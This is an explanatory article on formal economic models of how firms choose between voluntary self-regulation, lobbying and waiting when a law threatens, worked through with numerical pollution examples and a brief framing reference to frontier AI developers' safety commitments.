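# Self-Regulation or Lobbying: Formal Models of How Firms Respond to Regulatory Threats, and What They Say About Frontier AI

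## The choice a firm faces when regulation threatens

Self-regulation is costly restraint that a firm or industry adopts without a legal requirement. For example, a chemical company might cut its emissions further than the law requires, or an AI developer might test a model for dangerous capabilities when no law requires it to. Firms may do this to save money or to win customers who care about it, but political economists have concentrated on another motive. A firm that expects a law may regulate itself to some degree now, so that the people who would push for the law no longer find it worth the trouble. Economists call this preemption.

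Formal models of preemption date from the early 1990s, and most concern pollution. Readers often draw the simple lesson that a moderate threat of regulation leads firms to make voluntary efforts, while a strong threat, or one that firms can easily block, leads them to lobby. Advice to governments has tended to differ. Segerson's (2018) review of voluntary pollution control cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them. The disagreement now matters in practice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, whose developers publish safety commitments while legislators consider binding rules.

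### Volunteer, lobby or wait

The American chemical industry chose to regulate itself in the 1980s, after a release of toxic chemicals from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, surveyed Americans and found that they trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms. The association then created Responsible Care, a program of health, safety and environmental commitments, and required every member to join. Fred Webber, a former president of the association, called the program "the industry's franchise to operate". The economist Thomas Lyon, who recounted this history in the magazine Regulation (2003), lists forestalling excessive government intervention among the program's main goals.

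Lobbying is spending by firms to make a law less likely or less strict. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration floated a carbon tax and a broader tax on the energy content of fuels. It met quick resistance, gave up on the tax by June, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programs instead. Lyon describes lobbying as an attempt to win the political contest, whereas self-regulation that actually reduces pollution changes where the contest starts, because the firm's opponents then have less left to ask for.

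A firm can also wait. It then spends nothing on restraint or influence, but bears the full cost of compliance if a law passes. Waiting makes sense if the firm thinks the law is unlikely, or thinks that no voluntary measure it could afford would satisfy the law's supporters. Real firms mix the three responses, and may promise restraint while paying lobbyists.

A firm's cheapest response to a regulatory threat depends on three parts of the threat. The first is the probability of passage, ρ, the chance that a proposed law is enacted once its advocates have entered politics. The second is strictness, M, the level of effort the law would require. The third is the organizing cost, k, which advocates must pay to enter the political process. They have to raise money, hire staff and recruit supporters before any legislator takes up their cause, and they lose what they spent if the bill fails. Even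 a strict law that would almost certainly pass poses no danger to an industry if nobody can afford to start the campaign for it.

### Where the idea comes from

The interest in organizing costs goes back to George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that regulation often serves the industry it covers because a few firms with a great deal at stake can organize more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. In 1976, Sam Peltzman developed the argument into a fuller model, in which a politician weighs producers' support against consumers' and so rarely gives either side everything. In 1983, Gary Becker modeled pressure groups that compete directly. Each spends to pull policy its way, and the outcome depends on how effectively each turns money into influence.

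In all three theories the firm seeks influence and leaves its own conduct alone. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, gave it the other option. Their firm is a monopolist, and their legislators can each propose a bill to regulate it. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates the mechanism. Each legislator gains B if regulation comes, whoever proposes it, and pays b to draft and promote a bill personally. Every legislator would therefore prefer that a colleague did the work, and in equilibrium each one proposes a bill only some of the time. With N legislators, the chance that at least one of them does so is

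1 − (b/B)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose there are two legislators and the cost of a bill, b, is half the gain from regulation, B. The chance of regulation is then 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. If the monopolist lowers its price, consumers have less to gain from regulation, so B shrinks. If B shrinks until b/B = 0.8, the chance of regulation drops to 36 percent. Glazer and McMillan proved that the threatened monopolist always charges less than it would without the threat, and does so to reduce the risk of regulation.

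In Saglam's simulations, the result also holds when legislators do not know the firm's costs. The threatened firm always holds its price down, and less efficient firms hold it down more. A firm with costs near the highest legislators think possible may charge less under the threat than it would under regulation.

The same reasoning applies beyond prices. In Suijs's (2019) model of financial disclosure, firms with risky investments tell investors just enough that a mandatory disclosure rule would no longer be worth its cost. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 2000) combines preemption and organizing costs in the model that most later work on pollution builds on.

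### What a firm will agree to under threat

The simplest way to treat a regulatory threat is as an expected cost. If a law would cost a firm $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing, a firm that cares only about expected cost should accept any voluntary target that costs it $3 million or less, provided that accepting removes the threat. This is the core of the model in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), which studies agreements between a regulator and polluters under the threat of a possible law. Their widely cited journal article on the subject, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, followed in 1998.

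Numbers from Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004) illustrate the rule. An industry chooses an amount of effort z, such as emissions cut or safety work done. The effort costs the industry z² in total, so each additional unit costs more than the last, and it is worth z to advocates. The net benefit to society is z − z², which is largest at z = 1/2, where the cost of a little more effort equals its value. A regulator who wants to maximize net benefit therefore proposes a law requiring effort M = 1/2, and complying with it costs the industry M², or 0.25.

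With a chance ρ of passage, the expected cost of the law is ρM². Voluntary effort V costs V². The industry gains from volunteering as long as V² ≤ ρM², and taking square roots gives the most that it will volunteer:

V ≤ √ρ·M.

At ρ = 0.8 this comes to 0.447, close to the 0.5 the law would require. The square root matters more when the law is unlikely. At ρ = 0.2 the industry would still accept up to 0.224, about 45 percent of the effort the law would require, to avoid a one-in-five chance of the law. This is because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, so the early units are worth undertaking even when the risk of having to do everything is small.

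The regulator also gains from a deal. When ρ = 0.8, waiting for the law gives it an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A voluntary target gives it more once z − z² exceeds 0.2, which happens above z = 0.276. Any target between 0.276 and 0.447 therefore leaves both sides better off than waiting for the law, and a similar range exists for every ρ between 0 and 1. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that, for a single firm, a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that a higher probability of the law generally raises the agreed effort.

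Voluntary effort may also be cheaper than legally required effort, because the firm picks its own methods. If it cost 0.8z² in the example, the industry facing ρ = 0.8 would accept the full effort of 1/2. Segerson and Miceli conclude only that, if the law is likely enough, the socially best level of effort is possible but not guaranteed.

### What it takes to keep advocates out

The models so far take the threat of regulation as given. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, it comes from an advocacy group that must decide whether a campaign is worth its organizing cost, k. The game has three stages. The industry first chooses its voluntary effort, V. The group then sees V and decides whether to pay k and enter; if it does, the regulator proposes the law. In the last stage, the proposal passes with probability ρ or fails.

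Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last stage. To predict what a given V will achieve, the industry must know how advocates will respond to it, and to decide whether to enter, advocates must know their chances of getting the law. Working backwards bases each player's choice on an accurate forecast of what follows.

The last stage is a lottery, and it needs no decision. In the stage before it, advocates who stay out keep V. Advocates who enter get M with probability ρ, get V otherwise, and pay k in both cases. Entering therefore improves their position by ρ(M − V) on average, at a cost of k, and they stay out when

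ρ(M − V) ≤ k, which is the same as V ≥ M − k/ρ.

So M − k/ρ is the least voluntary effort that keeps advocates out. The industry can stop short of M by k/ρ, and this gap is widest when organizing is expensive or the law is unlikely to pass, since advocates bear the organizing cost k either way but benefit only if the law passes. If k/ρ is at least as large as M, advocates stay out even when the industry does nothing. Lyon and Maxwell call such advocates blockaded.

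The industry's opening move is to choose a level of effort. With ρ = 0.8 and k = 0.05, the gap k/ρ is 0.0625, and the least effort that keeps advocates out is 0.4375. The table gives the industry's expected cost at several levels of effort.

| Voluntary effort V | Advocates' average gain from entering, ρ(M − V) | Do they pay 0.05 to enter? | Industry's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.200 |
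| 0.2 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.208 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.232 |
| 0.4375 | 0.05 | No | 0.191 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No | 0.250 |

Self-regulating too little to prevent a campaign is worse for the industry than doing nothing. At V = 0.4, the industry has paid for most of what the law would demand, and advocates campaign anyway. Its cost drops only when V reaches 0.4375, then rises again because further effort gives no more protection. The industry therefore has two options worth considering, doing nothing or setting V to exactly M − k/ρ, which is 0.4375 here.

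It volunteers when the least that keeps advocates out does not exceed the most that it is willing to give:

M − k/ρ ≤ √ρ·M.

Here 0.4375 is below 0.447, so the industry volunteers 0.4375 and no campaign takes place. Volunteering costs 0.191, only about 4 percent less than the expected cost of waiting, 0.200. If the organizing cost were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the industry would need to volunteer 0.45 to prevent a campaign. That would cost 0.2025, so the industry would do better to wait and risk a law.

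The advocates gain from the industry's voluntary action. They get 0.4375 without spending anything, whereas a campaign against an industry that had done nothing would have brought them 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.35, on average. They don't campaign because the industry has already given them most of what a law could, and the rest isn't worth the cost of a campaign. A campaign would be no harder to run than before and no less likely to get the law passed.

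### What the example assumes

The result depends on the industry being unable to reverse its effort. Lyon and Maxwell treat V as a sunk investment, like scrubbers installed on a smokestack, which are much harder to undo than a published promise. If the industry could drop its effort once advocates stopped pushing for regulation, the advocates would have much less reason to stop.

The model also treats the industry as a single actor. In practice, each firm would like its competitors to make the effort that protects them all, which economists call free-riding. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

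The probability ρ is also fixed no matter how much the two sides spend on lobbying, so the industry in the example chooses only between volunteering and waiting. Lyon and Maxwell report that an earlier version of their paper, in which lobbying by both sides determined ρ, gave qualitatively similar results. That is somewhat reassuring, but it does not settle what happens when lobbying is very cheap or very effective.

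The model assumes that both sides know all the numbers, including k. An industry that knows its opponents' budget can stop at exactly 0.4375, but one that has to guess may volunteer too little and face a campaign anyway, or volunteer more than it needed to. Lyon and Maxwell analyze this uncertainty in the same paper. They also assume that a law is enforced perfectly and at no cost. Weak enforcement would make the law cheaper for the industry and less valuable to advocates.

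Finally, some firms, unlike the industry in the example, do not want to avoid the law. In 1988, after new evidence linked CFC refrigerants to ozone layer damage, DuPont, then their largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Lyon's article in Regulation notes that DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes. DuPont's pledge was widely credited with helping to motivate governments to tighten the international limits in 1990, and the company gained more from the change than any of its rivals.

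## How advocates' organizing costs shape voluntary effort

In the running example, advocates paid 0.05 to campaign, and the law then passed with a chance of 0.8 no matter how much either side spent. Maxwell and colleagues built a fuller model, in which the organizing cost can take any value and firms and consumers compete to shape the rule. They concluded that firms volunteer more as organizing gets cheaper, up to a point, and that consumers can gain when firms preempt them. Their March 1998 working paper gives the equations, and the abstract of the final article, published in 2000, repeats the working paper's claims word for word.

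### Three stages, solved from the last

Firms first choose V, the amount of pollution control to install before any law requires it. Consumers, who buy the firms' product and also suffer from their pollution, see V and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides spend money to influence policymakers, who then require some additional amount of control, R. Finally, the firms produce and sell, each with total control Z = V + R.

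As in the running example, firms cannot reverse V. A logging company, for instance, could commit itself by selling a conservation easement, a contract that lets an environmental group require selective logging instead of clear-cutting. All the firms are identical and no newcomer can enter the market, so no firm gains a competitive advantage from a strict rule the way DuPont did with CFCs.

The last stage is Cournot competition, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm chooses how much to produce on the assumption that its rivals' output will not change, and the price settles at the level where buyers take everything on offer. If Q is total output and P(Q) the price, a firm that produces q earns

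[P(Q) − c(Z)] · q − g(Z),

where c(Z) is the cost of making one unit and g(Z) is the cost of the control equipment. Both costs rise with Z, and each additional unit of control adds more to them than the last. In equilibrium each firm produces

q* = [P(Q*) − c(Z)] / [−P′(Q*)],

where −P′ is the amount by which one more unit of output pushes the price down. In other words, a firm stops expanding when its margin on another unit equals what it would lose on the units it already sells.

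Suppose two firms face a price of 10 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Each firm then produces 3 units, the price is 4, and each earns 9. If pollution control raises the unit cost to 2.5, each produces 2.5 units, the price rises to 5, and each earns 6.25 before paying for equipment. Consumers also lose, because two-thirds of the cost increase is passed on to them in the price. Consumers in the model therefore want only limited control, since beyond some point the higher price outweighs the benefit of cleaner air.

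### The contest over the rule

In this model, the organizing cost k (f in the original) is a fixed amount that each consumer pays to learn how the pollution affects them, work out which rules would help and agree on a strategy with the others. Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' organizing cost at zero, partly for Stigler's reason that a few firms organize more easily than many consumers, and partly because firms can estimate what a rule will cost them more easily than consumers can estimate how it will affect their health.

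Once consumers have entered, each firm spends l on lobbying and each consumer spends m. The additional control that policymakers require, R, rises with consumers' spending and falls with firms' spending. Each additional dollar moves it less than the last, since policymakers have limited time for any one issue. A firm chooses l to maximize

π(V + R) − l,

where π(Z) is its profit from the production stage. It keeps spending until

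π′(Z) · R_l = 1.

Here π′(Z) is the change in profit from one more unit of control, and R_l is the change in the requirement from one more dollar of the firm's lobbying. Both are negative, so their product, the profit saved by another dollar of lobbying, is positive. A firm stops lobbying when another dollar would save exactly one dollar of profit.

A consumer's well-being depends on the price of the product and on the damage from pollution, D, so each consumer chooses m to maximize

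U(P(Z), D(Z)) − m,

and spends until

U′(Z) · R_m = 1.

U′(Z) combines the gain from less pollution with the loss from a higher price. It starts positive and shrinks as control increases. Each consumer counts only their own benefit, although a stricter rule helps every other consumer too. The same is true of firms, which also lobby separately, but there are fewer of them.

### Why voluntary effort makes consumers soft and firms tough

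Voluntary effort changes how hard each side fights. In the running example, effort z costs the industry z², so going from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.01, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 costs 0.09, nine times as much for the same increase. An industry that has already done a lot has much more reason to resist the next step. That step is also worth less to consumers, who have already received the most valuable part of the cleanup, so they have less reason to push for it.

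Maxwell and colleagues derive both effects by asking how each side's best level of lobbying changes with V if the other side's spending stays the same:

dl/dV = −π″R_l / [π″(R_l)² + π′R_ll] > 0

dm/dV = −U″R_m / [U″(R_m)² + U′R_mm] < 0

Voluntary effort affects lobbying through π″ and U″, which measure how quickly further control becomes more costly to firms and less valuable to consumers. (R_ll and R_mm measure how quickly the returns to lobbying diminish.) If every unit of control cost firms the same and were worth the same to consumers, π″ and U″ would be zero and voluntary effort would not affect how hard either side lobbies. When costs rise and benefits fall with each unit, voluntary effort makes firms "tough" and consumers "soft", in the terms of entry-deterrence theory, which studies how established firms keep competitors out of a market.

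Voluntary effort benefits advocates whether or not they enter politics, but it benefits them more if they stay out, so it can discourage entry. In the running example, each additional unit of V is worth a full unit to advocates who stay out but only 0.2 to those who enter, because they keep it only if the law fails. In ordinary entry deterrence, by contrast, a company that wants to keep out a competitor should avoid investments that make the market more attractive to newcomers, because nothing the company does changes what the competitor earns by staying out.

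*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules.

Firms gain nothing from becoming tough if the contest happens anyway. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under a condition discussed below, voluntary effort reduces the additional control that policymakers require, but by less than one unit for each unit volunteered. Total control therefore rises, and so does the firms' spending on lobbying. As in the running example, firms volunteer to prevent the contest, and would not do so merely to soften a rule they expect.

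### How effort changes with the organizing cost

Two limits determine whether firms volunteer. The least effort that keeps consumers out leaves them indifferent between staying out and fighting:

U(V) = U(Z(V)) − m(V) − k,

where Z(V) is the total control that a contest would produce after firms have volunteered V, and m(V) is what each consumer would spend on it. The most that firms will volunteer, Vmax, leaves them with the same profit as a contest against consumers who have received nothing:

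π(Vmax) = π(Z(0)) − l(0).

The organizing cost k appears only in the consumers' condition, where it reduces their payoff from fighting. A higher k therefore means that firms need less voluntary effort to prevent a fight. Proposition 1 of the paper follows from this. If k is above a blockade level, consumers stay out even when firms do nothing, so firms do nothing. Below that level, firms volunteer more as k falls, until the effort required exceeds Vmax and firms prefer the contest.

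In the running example, with ρ = 0.8 and M = 0.5, the least effort that keeps advocates out is 0.5 − k/0.8. The table shows what happens as organizing gets cheaper.

| Organizing cost k | Effort needed to keep advocates out | What the industry does | Industry's expected cost | Advocates' expected gain, net of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0 | Nothing, and no campaign follows | 0 | 0 |
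| 0.3 | 0.125 | Volunteers 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Volunteers 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | Volunteers 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 0.4375 | Volunteers 0.4375 | 0.191 | 0.4375 |
| 0.043 | 0.446 | Volunteers 0.446 | 0.199 | 0.446 |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | Nothing, and advocates campaign | 0.200 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Nothing, and advocates campaign | 0.200 | 0.40 |

A campaign brings advocates 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so they won't organize if the organizing cost k is above 0.4, the blockade level. The lower threshold is about 0.042. The industry will volunteer at most √0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.447, which is just enough to keep advocates out when k = 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.447).

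As k falls from 0.4, voluntary effort rises steadily from zero to 0.447, then drops back to zero at k = 0.042. An industry facing very well-organized opponents might therefore volunteer nothing. An observer who compared only industries facing moderately well-organized opponents might conclude that stronger opponents always lead to more voluntary effort, because that pattern holds among those industries.

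Maxwell and colleagues apply their model to an American law of 1986 that made manufacturers report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The law lowered environmental groups' organizing costs because they no longer had to find out for themselves who released what. The model predicts that its effect would depend on how well organized the groups already were. The law may have started voluntary cleanup where groups had been too weak to campaign at all. It would have had less effect in states with large, established groups, some of which may already have collected their own data. In a state with an extremely strong environmental lobby, such as California, it could have led firms to abandon self-regulation because they now thought regulation was inevitable. The paper also uses state data to test the link between environmental groups and emissions.

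### What decides whether there is a lower threshold

In the running example, as long as the law is not certain to pass, there is always a lower threshold for organizing costs, below which the industry prefers to wait. Advocates with no organizing cost will campaign for any improvement. To keep them out, the industry would have to volunteer the full 0.5, at a guaranteed cost of 0.25, while waiting costs it only 0.2 on average.

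The fuller model may have no lower threshold, because advocates must also pay for lobbying, and that expense can deter them even if organizing costs nothing. Suppose that in the running example a campaign also costs the advocates 0.03 in lobbying and the industry 0.02, and that the chance of passage after both have lobbied is still 0.8. If organizing costs nothing (k = 0), the industry needs to volunteer 0.5 − 0.03/0.8, or 0.4625, to prevent a campaign. This costs it 0.214, while a fight would cost 0.2 plus 0.02 in lobbying, or 0.22. The industry therefore volunteers, and it continues to do so at every organizing cost below the blockade level.

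Whether firms ever stop volunteering depends on how much both sides would spend if the contest took place. Consumers tend to spend a lot when control is very valuable to them and stays valuable as they get more of it. They also tend to spend a lot when control quickly becomes expensive for firms, because firms then spend heavily to resist it and consumers have to match them. Maxwell and colleagues report that in numerical examples, cases with and without a lower threshold "can easily occur". They add that firms whose equipment can reach only a certain level of cleanliness would be more likely to preempt, since a stricter rule would force them to scrap it.

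The theory therefore shows only that cheap organizing can lead firms to fight, and that this is more likely when lobbying is cheap for both sides relative to the stakes.

### Why the contest regulates too little

To assess welfare, Maxwell and colleagues compare the outcome with the best possible rule and with what firms and consumers would have received from a contest.

With Nf firms and Nc consumers, the best rule maximizes their combined well-being, Nf·π(Z) + Nc·U(Z). It sets control at the level where

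π′(Z) / U′(Z) = −Nc / Nf.

Dividing the firms' lobbying condition by the consumers' gives the level that the contest produces:

π′(Z) / U′(Z) = R_m / R_l.

With 10 firms and 1,000 consumers, the best rule increases control until the next unit costs each firm $100 for every $1 it is worth to each consumer, because 10 × $100 equals 1,000 × $1. In the contest, if the last dollar of lobbying is equally effective on both sides, control stops far too early, when the next unit costs each firm only $1 for every $1 it is worth to each consumer. Each consumer lobbies as if nobody else would benefit, and because consumers far outnumber firms, much more of the benefit than of the cost goes uncounted.

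Diminishing returns to lobbying also work against consumers, because they win a rule only if they outspend the firms, and the side that spends more gets less from its last dollar. If consumers' last dollar is half as effective as the firms', control stops increasing when the next unit would cost each firm only 50 cents for every $1 it is worth to each consumer. Proposition 3 combines the two effects and shows that if consumers outnumber firms and the contest leads to some regulation, that regulation falls short of the socially best amount.

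The running example leaves out this problem. Its regulator proposes the socially best level, 0.5, and the public gets less on average only because the law fails one time in five. Regulation looks less favorable in Maxwell and colleagues' model, where even a rule that consumers win is too lax.

Preemption may make matters better or worse by this standard. When organizing is cheap, firms may volunteer more than the contest would have required, to avoid the cost of lobbying. When it is expensive, they volunteer very little. In the running example, a campaign against an industry that had done nothing produces 0.4 on average, and the industry volunteers more than this only if k is between 0.042 and 0.08. At k = 0.2 it volunteers 0.25, which leaves the air dirtier than a campaign would have on average.

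### Why consumers can gain from staying out

Under Proposition 4, preemption still leaves both firms and consumers better off than a contest with no voluntary effort. Firms must be better off, since they would not volunteer if fighting were more profitable. The argument for consumers has two steps.

The first step concerns consumers who do fight. If firms have already volunteered V, these consumers end up with more total control than if firms had volunteered nothing, and they spend less on lobbying to get it. So they prefer fighting firms that have volunteered to fighting firms that have not. The second step concerns consumers who stay out. Firms volunteer only as much as they need to, which leaves consumers indifferent between staying out and fighting. Together the steps give

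U(V) = U(Z(V)) − m(V) − k > U(Z(0)) − m(0) − k.

The left side is consumers' payoff when firms preempt them, and the right side is the payoff they would have got from fighting firms that had done nothing.

In the running example, the advocates gain exactly (1 − ρ)V from preemption, which is the value of having V in the cases where the law would have failed. With k = 0.2, they receive 0.25 without a campaign. With a campaign, they would receive 0.4 on average and spend 0.2, leaving 0.2. The difference is 0.05, which matches (1 − ρ)V = 0.2 × 0.25.

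Suijs and Wielhouwer reach a similar result for financial disclosure in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*. When investments carry little risk, both managers and investors may strictly prefer that firms disclose enough to deter regulation.

The first step of the argument depends on how the two sides' lobbying interacts. An additional dollar from firms might make an additional dollar from consumers less effective, for example if industry advertising casts doubt on consumer groups' evidence, or it might make it more effective. Gary Becker, whose model of pressure groups the influence game follows, saw no general reason to expect either. Maxwell and colleagues prove their result only for cases where the interaction is small. If the interaction is large, voluntary effort could weaken consumers so much that they would have been better off fighting firms that had done nothing.

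Suppose that, in the running example, voluntary effort impresses legislators and lowers the chance that the law passes. With k = 0.05, advocates would have got an average of 0.35 from a campaign against an industry that had done nothing. If volunteering lowered the chance of passage from 0.8 to 0.3, the industry could prevent a campaign with effort of just 0.5 − 0.05/0.3, or 0.333, and the advocates would be worse off. This happens only when the chance falls below one in three, so for a well-organized group the welfare result holds unless voluntary effort greatly reduces the chance of passage. For a group with high organizing costs, a smaller reduction is enough to overturn the result. With k = 0.2, advocates are worse off once the chance falls below two in three.

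A bigger worry, to my mind the most serious for any practical use of Proposition 4, is who pays for the campaign.

All consumers in the model are identical and share the cost of a campaign, so each saves money when there is none. In practice, a few members usually pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Someone who breathes the same air but never contributes saves nothing when there is no campaign. That person would get 0.4 on average from a campaign, but only 0.25 from preemption at k = 0.2. Noncontributors gain from preemption only when the industry volunteers more than a campaign would have brought on average, which in the running example requires k below 0.08.

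The welfare effect of self-regulation also depends on what the government would otherwise do. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, find that self-regulation raises welfare if the regulator can only seek a law, but lowers it if she would otherwise have negotiated an agreement with the firm.

### Whether to pay for consumers' campaigns

Several American states fund offices with names like "Division of Ratepayer Advocates" to represent consumers when utilities ask to change their rates. This lowers consumers' organizing costs. The subsidy helps consumers who could not otherwise afford to enter politics, because firms that had ignored them now have a reason to make voluntary efforts. But Maxwell and colleagues warn that if organizing costs fall too far, firms may stop volunteering and fight instead, and consumers may then be worse off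 (Proposition 4).

In the running example, a subsidy can leave advocates worse off. Advocates with k = 0.05 receive 0.4375 from a voluntary industry. If a subsidy of 0.02 lowers their cost to 0.03, the industry stops volunteering, and they get 0.4 − 0.03, or 0.37. Even a subsidy that covers the whole cost brings them only 0.4. The loss to society is larger, because somebody still has to pay for the campaign. The net benefit of the industry's effort is 0.246 without the subsidy. With it, the law's average net benefit is 0.2, which falls to 0.15 after the campaign's cost of 0.05.

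Advocates with higher costs face less risk from a subsidy. If k is 0.2, a subsidy of 0.1 raises voluntary effort from 0.25 to 0.375, and the government never has to pay it if it covers only campaigns that take place, though funding a permanent office costs money either way. Any group with k above 0.08 would gain even from a subsidy that covered all its costs and ended voluntary effort, because a free campaign yields an average of 0.4, more than the industry had been volunteering. The warning applies only where a lower threshold exists, and to groups already close to it.

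How many groups this describes depends on ρ, the chance of passage. In the running example, the lower threshold is a fraction 1 − √ρ of the blockade level. With ρ = 0.8, the industry refuses to volunteer when organizing costs are in the bottom 11 percent of the range at which a campaign is worthwhile. With ρ = 0.2, that share rises to 55 percent. Subsidies are therefore more likely to end voluntary effort when the law that advocates want is unlikely to pass.

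The effect of a subsidy also depends on whether it comes before or after the industry acts. Suppose the industry has already made an irreversible effort of 0.4375, expecting advocates to face a cost of 0.05, and the government then lowers that cost to 0.03. A campaign is now worthwhile, and the advocates' average gain rises to 0.4575. The industry's expected cost rises to 0.238, more than the 0.2 it would have faced if it had done nothing. The government can do this to an industry once. Other industries that see this have less reason to volunteer, because the organizing cost no longer assures them that their effort will satisfy advocates. Maxwell and colleagues similarly describe the organizing cost as an implicit commitment by consumers to accept a certain level of self-regulation.

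To reduce the risk, Maxwell and colleagues favor an antitrust policy that lets an industry agree on common pollution limits. Because of free-riding, firms that cannot coordinate stop volunteering at a higher organizing cost than firms that can. A subsidy to consumer groups, which lowers their organizing costs, would therefore be less likely to push a coordinated industry into a fight.

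## Whether a likelier or stricter law brings more voluntary effort

In the running example, an industry volunteers 0.4375 when a law has an 80 percent chance of passing, nothing at 70 or 50 percent, and 0.167 at 15 percent. Voluntary effort drops to zero and then reappears as the law becomes less likely. This pattern is the main result of the paper by Lyon and Maxwell that supplied the example's numbers.

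In 2004, most economists and policymakers believed that only a strong threat would bring much voluntary effort. Segerson and Miceli had found that firms generally agree to more effort when a law is more likely. But some companies were acting without a strong threat. A group of 28 large companies had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions 4 percent below 1998–2001 levels by 2006, even though the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

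### Why effort disappears at middling probabilities

The industry volunteers when the least effort that keeps advocates out, M − k/ρ, does not exceed the most it will give, √ρ·M. Both rise with the probability of passage, ρ. With an organizing cost k of 0.05, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the least that advocates will accept from 0.167 to 0.333, but raises the most that the industry will give only from 0.194 to 0.274, so the industry stops volunteering. At higher probabilities, the least that advocates will accept levels off, and the most that the industry will give catches up.

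Rearranging the condition shows why. The industry volunteers when

ρ(M − √ρ·M) ≤ k.

The left side is what advocates would gain on average by campaigning against an industry that had already given as much as it was willing to. If the law is unlikely, the advocates have much left to gain but will probably lose. If the law is almost certain, they will probably win, but they have little left to gain because the industry is willing to give nearly everything the law would require. In between, the possible gain and the chance of winning are both large enough to justify a campaign. The table gives the figures for M = 0.5 and k = 0.05.

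| Chance of passage ρ | Most the industry will volunteer | What a law would add to that | Advocates' average gain from campaigning anyway | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.034 | Nothing, and no campaign follows |
| 0.15 | 0.194 | 0.306 | 0.046 | Volunteers 0.167 |
| 0.30 | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.068 | Nothing, and advocates campaign |
| 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.073 | Nothing, and advocates campaign |
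| 0.70 | 0.418 | 0.082 | 0.057 | Nothing, and advocates campaign |
| 0.80 | 0.447 | 0.053 | 0.042 | Volunteers 0.4375 |
| 0.95 | 0.487 | 0.013 | 0.012 | Volunteers 0.447 |

When ρ is at most 0.10, advocates would gain at most 0.05 on average from a campaign, even if the industry had done nothing, so they don't campaign. As ρ rises from 0.10 to about 0.17, the industry's voluntary effort climbs from zero to 0.206. Between about 0.17 and 0.75, the industry makes no voluntary effort and risks the legislature passing a law. Above 0.75, it volunteers again, with effort starting at 0.433 and reaching 0.45 when the law is certain.

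At ρ = 0.15 the industry volunteers because a small effort is enough to keep advocates from campaigning. At ρ = 1 it volunteers a large effort to avoid a slightly larger one required by law. Advocates are then sure to win, but they would still have to spend 0.05 on the campaign, so they accept 0.45 in place of 0.5, and the industry's cost falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. As Lyon and Maxwell put it, the industry captures most of what the advocates would have spent on politics.

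The steep drop in voluntary effort at 0.17 leaves advocates worse off. When the law's chance of passing is just below that point, they receive 0.206 without campaigning. Just above it, they have to campaign, and they receive about 0.035 on average, net of the campaign's cost. The law would need a 51 percent chance of passing before they were as well off as they had been just below 17 percent. Society as a whole is worse off over a wider range. An effort of 0.206 has a net benefit of about 0.164, while a campaign against an industry that has done nothing yields at most 0.138, net of its cost, at any probability between 0.17 and 0.75.

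Lyon and Maxwell show that the gap narrows as the organizing cost k rises, and eventually closes. In their formulas, the advocates' gain from campaigning anyway peaks at ρ = 4/9, where it equals 4M/27, or about 0.074 when M is 0.5. If k is higher than that, the industry volunteers at every probability high enough to tempt advocates into a campaign. At k = 0.07 the gap runs only from about 0.33 to 0.57, whereas at k = 0.02 it runs from about 0.05 to 0.91. A very low organizing cost ends voluntary effort at every probability below 1, not only at the 0.8 used in the last section.

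The gap would remain even if every unit of effort cost the same. The industry would then give at most ρM, and with k = 0.05 it would refuse to volunteer between about 0.11 and 0.89. Costs that rise with each unit narrow the gap because the early units cost little.

### An agreement that neither side can make

At ρ = 0.5, the industry and the advocates would both prefer a voluntary effort of 0.3 to what actually happens. The effort would cost the industry 0.09, compared with 0.125 for waiting, and would give the advocates 0.3, compared with the 0.2 they can expect from a campaign after subtracting its cost. But once the industry has made the effort, a campaign would still give the advocates a 50% chance of gaining another 0.2. That chance is worth 0.1, twice the cost of organizing, so they would campaign anyway. The industry can foresee this, so it does not make the effort.

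Segerson and Miceli did not find this problem because their polluter deals with a regulator, and an agreement removes the threat. Lyon and Maxwell's advocates cannot promise not to campaign, so the industry has to concede enough that they no longer want to. At middling probabilities, those concessions cost the industry more than avoiding the law is worth. The two models therefore differ less in how firms respond to probability than in whether anyone can withdraw the threat.

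### One industry over time

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that their result may describe how an industry behaves as a policy issue matures. As the chance of a law rises, the industry might take voluntary measures early, then none for a while, and then more shortly before the law would pass. They think this might help explain why environmental groups applaud some voluntary measures and distrust others.

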